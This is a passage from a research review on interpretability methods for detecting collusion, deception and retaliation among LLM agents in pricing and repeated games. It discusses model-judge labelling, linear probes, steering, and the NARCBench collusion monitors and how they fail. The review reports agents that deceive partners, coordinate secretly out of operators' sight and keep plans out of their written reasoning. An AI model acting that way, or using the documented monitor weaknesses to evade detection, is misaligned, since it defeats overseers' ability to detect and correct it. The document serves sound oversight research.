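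As a next step, Lee and Park suggest presenting agents with hypothetical moves by a competitor. Forced price cuts would be the most direct way to do this, because an investigator could compare the agent's response with what it had written beforehand.

### Model judges and human coders

Transcripts are usually too long for people to read in full, so researchers have language models label them. Tran and Yu thoroughly checked this labelling for their traders' notes and reasoning. GPT-5.4-mini answered six yes-or-no questions about each text, including whether the trader considered cooperating with another informed trader and whether it considered punishing one or being punished. The punishment question therefore combined fear of punishment with willingness to punish, which the coding scheme above separates.

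Two people, one of them an author, independently labelled 100 of the same texts without seeing the model's answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On the punishment question, one person answered yes for eight of the 100 texts and the other for seven of those eight, so they agreed on 99. Two people answering yes at random at those rates would agree on about 86. Kappa is therefore (0.99 − 0.86)/(1 − 0.86), or about 0.93, which is very high. Correcting for chance agreement matters because retaliation is rare. When asked whether a trader scaled down its order because of a rival, one person answered yes twice and the other never did. They agreed on 98 texts, but kappa was 0 because they would be expected to agree on that many by chance.

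The model judge found every case of punishment that either person had found, but there were only eight, so its true detection rate could be as low as about 63%. By the human labels, about three quarters of its punishment flags were correct. All seven flags on texts from traders told to punish were correct, but of the three on texts from other traders, one person accepted one and the other accepted none. Most of this judge's alarms could therefore be false in a deployed system where real threats are rare, so a person should read each flagged text.

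The judge was much worse at noticing when a trader tried to infer its rival's strategy, finding only 37% of the cases that human coders found. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, agreed with the coders on this question almost as well as the coders agreed with each other, so using a stronger judge can reduce such errors.

Keyword searches are easier to check, but someone also has to read the matches. In 382,700 notes and reasoning texts from traders without instructions to punish, the word "punish" appeared 48 times, and every time it referred to the market's reaction to an order. For traders told to punish, the judge found punishment in 38% of a sample of 150 responses. Even an agent with an explicit rule for retaliation may not mention it most of the time, so an investigator needs to sample many responses.

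Lee and Park checked their labelling model on 40 pieces of reasoning. Of the causal claims it listed, 87% were correct, and it found 93% of the claims in the texts. Its most common mistake was naming the wrong cause, such as attributing an effect of the agent's own price to the rival's price. This can make a remark about the agent's own pricing look like evidence that the agent reacts to its rival. The 40 texts came only from GPT-5 and Qwen-2.5 32B, so the check does not cover the Claude models, whose results were among the most interesting.

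OpenAI does not reveal the full reasoning of its models, so Tran and Yu could label only the GPT-5.4 traders' notes. They could have missed a plan to retaliate that appeared only in the hidden reasoning.

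## Reading punishment from model activations

When an agent's written reasoning is incomplete, an investigator who has the model's weights can examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Even before anyone has defected, a probe trained on these numbers could in principle detect the agent's willingness to punish.

No published study appears to have built a probe for how an agent would respond to a defection. Researchers have decoded an agent's next move, its partner's past moves and the presence of an instruction to collude.

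### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of several thousand numbers, h₁, h₂ and so on. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

To train the probe, researchers collect activations from two labelled groups, such as colluding and honest agents. The usual method, logistic regression, converts each score to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and finds the weights that make the correct labels most probable. The weights define a direction, and the score measures how far the activations extend along it.

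Researchers then score examples held out from training. They usually report AUROC, the probability that a random member of the positive group scores higher than a random member of the other group. It is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for guessing. If three punishers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three non-punishers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the punisher scores higher in eight of the nine pairings of a punisher with a non-punisher, so AUROC is 0.89.

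A probe trained to tell two groups apart can use any difference between them, whether or not the researchers intended it. If they compare agents told to punish price cuts with agents told to ignore them, the two prompts contain different words, which affect the activations even if no agent follows its instructions. If they compare price wars with periods without them, the probe may detect only low prices in the history. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, therefore attribute a high AUROC to a variable only if the groups differ in that variable and nothing else, apart from what the agents write because of it.

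### What a retaliation probe would have to separate

By this standard, a retaliation probe has to separate agents that have the same history and are about to make the same move, but would respond differently to a defection. Tran and Yu's deterred agents and enforcers nearly fit this description, because only forcing a price cut revealed the difference between them. But they had different weights because they had trained against different partners, so a probe could separate them by some other effect of that training.

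Using a single frozen model removes this problem but creates another. Two copies that receive exactly the same text have the same activations and the same probability of retaliating, so any systematic difference in how they respond to a defection must come from something else in their context, such as plans they wrote earlier. A probe that only recognised the wording of those plans would provide no information beyond what reading them does.

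An agent's activations may also contain no sign of a punishment strategy while play is peaceful. A Q-learner stores its response to a price cut in a table entry that it never uses while prices stay high. A language model may work out its response only after a defection appears in its prompt. A probe's failure to find signs of retaliation in peaceful rounds is therefore weak evidence that the agent would not retaliate.

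### Decoding moves and words in repeated games

The opponent's past moves are the easiest thing to decode. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3-8B 100 prompts for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In half of the prompts the opponent had defected in every past round, and in the other half it had always cooperated. A probe identified the opponent's history with 100% accuracy at every layer. They point out that the design guaranteed this result, because the two sets of prompts repeat different words.

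Llama-3-8B favoured defection on all 100 prompts, so there were no examples of it favouring cooperation with which to train a probe for the model's own move. The same problem would prevent training a retaliation probe on any model that always responds to a defection in the same way.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, decoded an agent's own move. They told Gemma-3-12B agents to deceive their partners and let them send messages. These agents promised to cooperate in 1,261 rounds. A probe perfectly separated the rounds in which the agent meant to keep its promise from those in which it meant to defect (AUROC 1.00). A classifier that saw only facts from the prompt, such as past moves, scored 0.76.

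This result is based on only 25 rounds in which the agent meant to cooperate. The researchers also took the activations from the point where the model states its move, so the activations should almost necessarily encode that move. Finally, a plan to defect now differs from a plan to defect if the partner defects.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), another study by the same team, has probably come closest to detecting thoughts of punishment. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model played 250 games against five scripted partners. The researchers used a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a set of activations makes the model more likely to produce. In 70.6% of rounds, words such as "punish" and "retaliate" were among the lens's top 20 candidates but did not appear in the written reasoning.

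This is good evidence that written reasoning leaves out concepts that are active in the model, but much weaker evidence about retaliation. The researchers divided each piece of reasoning into 40 segments and counted those in which the lens produced a punishment word. The share was 74% against a random partner, 70% against tit-for-tat, 68% against grim trigger and still 59% against a partner that always cooperated. It was highest against the random partner, whose moves could not be a response to anything the model did. As in a keyword search of a transcript, the words also don't distinguish punishment the model expects from punishment it has just received or intends to inflict.

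The same experiment also measured the model's expectations of its partner more directly. After each sentence of reasoning, the researchers asked the model which of the five strategies its partner was using and recorded the probability of each answer. By the end of its reasoning, the model identified tit-for-tat in 51% of rounds, but it identified grim trigger in only 21%, about the rate expected from guessing. Grim trigger is hard to identify partly because it looks like unconditional cooperation until the model defects. When the model did recognise tit-for-tat, it tended to cooperate, as an agent deterred by retaliation would. Because these results concern the model's expectations, they don't show what it would do to a partner that defected.

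### Steering and clamping

A probe can succeed by picking up information that the model never uses. To test whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers change the activations along it and observe what the model does. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations. Clamping sets the activations' component along the direction to a chosen value c:

h′ = h + (c − v·h)v,

where v is the direction, scaled to length one, and v·h is the current component.

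Lekeas and Stamatopoulos clamped one direction at one layer of Llama-3-8B, at the last token of prompts in which both players had defected in every past round. As they raised the clamp value c from −30 to 30, the model's probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0 to 0.925, compared with 0.393 without clamping.

A direction like this controls cooperation in general, and even that control may not generalise well. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos extracted the direction again from new prompts, they got three directions that nearly matched one another but were almost perpendicular to the original. Clamping a new direction raised cooperation to 0.51 at most. So the standard extraction method does not reliably find a direction that controls behaviour.

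The pattern also depends on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". Three larger models cooperated in every round when the moves had these names, but in only 36% to 52% of rounds when the moves were called Circle and Square. Inside Llama-3-8B, a late swing towards cooperation disappeared with the neutral names. The clamping tests used the original words, so they do not show that the direction would work with neutral names. Steering with the same direction also shifted choices in Stag Hunt, a coordination game whose moves have other names, which is some evidence that the direction has a broader meaning.

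Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, labelled the moves with colours from the start, green for cooperation and blue for defection. He took his steering directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into thousands of features, few of which are active at once and many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. He tested each feature he tried by steering the model after all 64 possible three-round histories. In Gemma-2B, steering with a feature associated with sacrifice moved the average probability of defection between 22% and 69%. A feature for good-faith negotiation lowered average defection by 28 percentage points.

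These averages don't indicate whether steering changed retaliation. The invented example below shows two features that lower average defection equally.

| | Defects after partner cooperates | Defects after partner defects | Average | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20% | 80% | 50% | 60 points |
| Feature A | 0% | 60% | 30% | 60 points |
| Feature B | 20% | 40% | 30% | 20 points |

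Feature A makes the agent more cooperative but no less likely to react to its partner. Feature B removes most of this reaction. Since Chojnacki ran every history, comparing them by the partner's last move could distinguish these two effects.

He also found features for the colours themselves that strongly affected the choice. He treats this as a check that steering works, but it also suggests that a feature can change play by making a word more likely. Swapping the meanings of the two colours would test for this.

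Counting an agent's moves after a defection is a safer way to measure the effect of steering on forgiveness than asking another model how forgiving the agent seems. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) derived a direction from a written description of forgiveness. Steering along it raised the forgiveness ratings that a GPT model gave the agent's play in every game they tested, but at high strengths the ratings matched the agent's actual strategies less closely. When they steered for altruism in a game about apologies, the ratings tripled while the amount offered rose by only half.

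### Probes for secret collusion

The largest body of work on probing groups of agents is about secret collusion, in which some agents hide their coordination from the others or from the people running the system. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) defines collusion as communication followed by harmful actions. This definition doesn't require anyone to punish a member who betrays the others, so a committee member who schemes with a partner counts as a colluder even if it would forgive any betrayal.

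In their benchmark, NARCBench, four agents vote on a decision. In half the runs, some agents receive secret instructions and a private channel for steering the vote. The researchers train a probe on colluding and honest agents, score every agent in a new run and combine the scores, for example by taking the highest. Detection reached an AUROC of 1.00 on the main tasks for all four models they tested. The best method for each model also scored 0.99 or more on blackjack games in which one player secretly signalled the card count to another.

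A monitor can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly when false alarms must be rare. On a harder set of tasks, such as sabotaging a code review, the best method caught only 38% of colluding runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 10 of 10,000 conversations involved collusion, a monitor with these rates would catch about 4 of them and raise about 100 false alarms.

The probes also did much worse when nobody had told the agents to collude. In one test, pairs of agents approved each other's work even though they could not check it properly, and the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.73. Rose and colleagues say these agents may have shown poor judgement rather than colluded deliberately.

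Mohsin and Rahman found a likely reason for the gap. Every colluder in NARCBench had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so the probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. They added agents that received the same instruction and a note that they had decided to refuse, and these agents then refused. A probe trained in the original way could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46).

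They then trained an improved probe whose honest examples included refusers, and a separate probe on agents that had all received the same prompt and could choose whether to join. The table gives the AUROC of both probes.

| Comparison | Improved probe | Free-choice probe |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, full context | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
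| Free choosers who joined and who refused | 0.86 | 0.98 |

For the middle row, Mohsin and Rahman rescored the same messages after deleting the instruction and the private conversation from the model's context. The improved probe lost most of its ability to separate the groups, so it had relied mainly on the deleted text. Some of the drop could come from the unfamiliar input, but the free-choice probe kept more of its accuracy after the same deletion. On a second task and with two other models, the improved probe still scored between 0.75 and 0.80 without the instruction. The instruction therefore seems to account for most, but not all, of the signal.

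The free-choice probe's 0.73 is encouraging because everyone had received the same instruction, so the probe could not use it to detect collusion. But the probe is not yet a reliable monitor. Even its best version caught only 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and it often flagged agents that were coordinating honestly in private.

Two more of their controls apply directly to punishment. The first is a rule that checks only whether anyone chose the colluders' option. It scored 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. A retaliation probe should likewise use activations from before the defection, or it may only detect the price war. The second is a classifier given only message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size. It scored 0.88 at separating colluders from ordinary honest agents but 0.54 at separating them from refusers, which suggests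 that comparing agents with similar prompts removes many accidental clues.

Mohsin and Rahman also tested whether the improved probe's direction affects behaviour. Erasing it from colluders' activations reduced the success rate of collusion from 41% to 26%, while erasing a random direction gave a rate of 43%. Adding the direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude. The direction therefore seems to help colluders succeed, but it is not enough to cause collusion.

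### A design for a retaliation probe

An investigator who has a model's weights can often copy a run and force a deviation, which is a more direct test of retaliation. A probe would still be useful for screening ordinary play cheaply, without disturbing the market or simulating the rival. Forced deviations would supply the labels for training it:

1. Give many copies of one frozen model the same prompt for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the moves named Circle and Square. Leave the strategy to the agent, and have each copy write a private plan before play begins.
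2. Let each copy play eight rounds with a partner that always cooperates. Keep the copies that cooperated throughout and are about to cooperate again, and record their activations just before they choose their move in round nine.
3. From each saved state, run 20 continuations in which the partner defects in round nine and 20 in which it cooperates. Hold the agent's own move in round nine at cooperation, and record its move in round ten.
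4. Subtract the share of defections after the partner cooperated from the share after it defected. Label agents with a large difference as punishers and agents with almost none as non-punishers.
5. Train the probe on the activations from the second step.

Suppose an agent defects in 17 of 20 continuations after a forced defection and in 1 of 20 without one. Its retaliation score is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80, with a margin of error of about 0.18. An agent that defects in 19 of 20 continuations either way has a retaliation score of zero. In a pricing game, researchers would also need to subtract the best-response baseline, or the probe could learn to detect ordinary competition rather than punishment.

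The punishers and non-punishers now have the same history and current move, but different plans. Some plans will contain a rule to retaliate, and the probe may detect that wording even in an agent that would not follow the rule, like the myopic GPT-5.2. The design therefore needs agents that serve the same purpose as Mohsin and Rahman's refusers.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Include agents whose plan or prompt contains a rule to retaliate, but which ignore a forced defection | The probe detects the rule |
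| Test on punishers and non-punishers whose plans don't mention defection | The probe depends on explicit wording |
| Train a text classifier on the same plans | The activations add nothing to the text |
| Swap the names of the moves and the order in which the prompt lists them | The probe detects a word or its position |
| Test on games and prompt wordings left out of training | The probe works in only one setting |

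If the probe scored 0.95 overall but only 0.50 when separating punishers from agents that wrote but ignored a retaliation rule, it would be detecting the rule. If it also scored well on that comparison and on plans that never mention defection, it would be detecting something closer to the agent's actual response.

The order in which the prompt lists the moves belongs in the table because Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that it affected activations. In six games with neutral names, the pattern across layers depended on whether Circle or Square came first. Swapping only the names could leave this ordering cue in place.

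Deleting the plans, as Mohsin and Rahman deleted the instruction, would leave all the copies with the same weights and the same text, so their activations would be identical and AUROC would be exactly 0.5. A better way to remove the influence of the plans is to train many copies of the model from different random seeds, give them all the same prompt without a plan, and test each with forced defections. Any difference would then come from the weights. Each training run would count as one observation, so this would need dozens of runs.

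Mohsin and Rahman's results are some evidence that a probe could transfer to such agents. They fine-tuned one model on colluders' replies, with the instruction removed, and another on honest agents' replies. The free-choice probe separated the two models with an AUROC of 0.93, although it may have detected a trace of the training text rather than a goal.

If the probe passes these tests, researchers can clamp its direction to zero and check whether retaliation changes. They should do this at every token while the agent reads a history that contains the forced defection. An edit made during an earlier peaceful round might not last, because the agent may reprocess the whole history before its next move.

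The direction contributes to retaliation if erasing it changes only the agent's response to defection. For example, erasing it might cut the agent's defection rate from 85% to 25% after the partner is forced to defect, but leave the rate at 5% when the partner cooperates. If both rates change by about the same amount, the direction affects cooperation in general. Researchers should repeat the test with random directions of the same size. They should also ask the agent unrelated questions, as *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) did with reasoning puzzles, to check that the edit has not damaged the model more broadly.

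Adding the direction to non-punishers' activations would test whether it is enough to make them retaliate. In both experiments, researchers should let play continue for several rounds and calculate the partner's discounted payoff with and without its defection. If the direction makes the agent retaliate once, defection may still be profitable, in which case the direction does not control deterrence.
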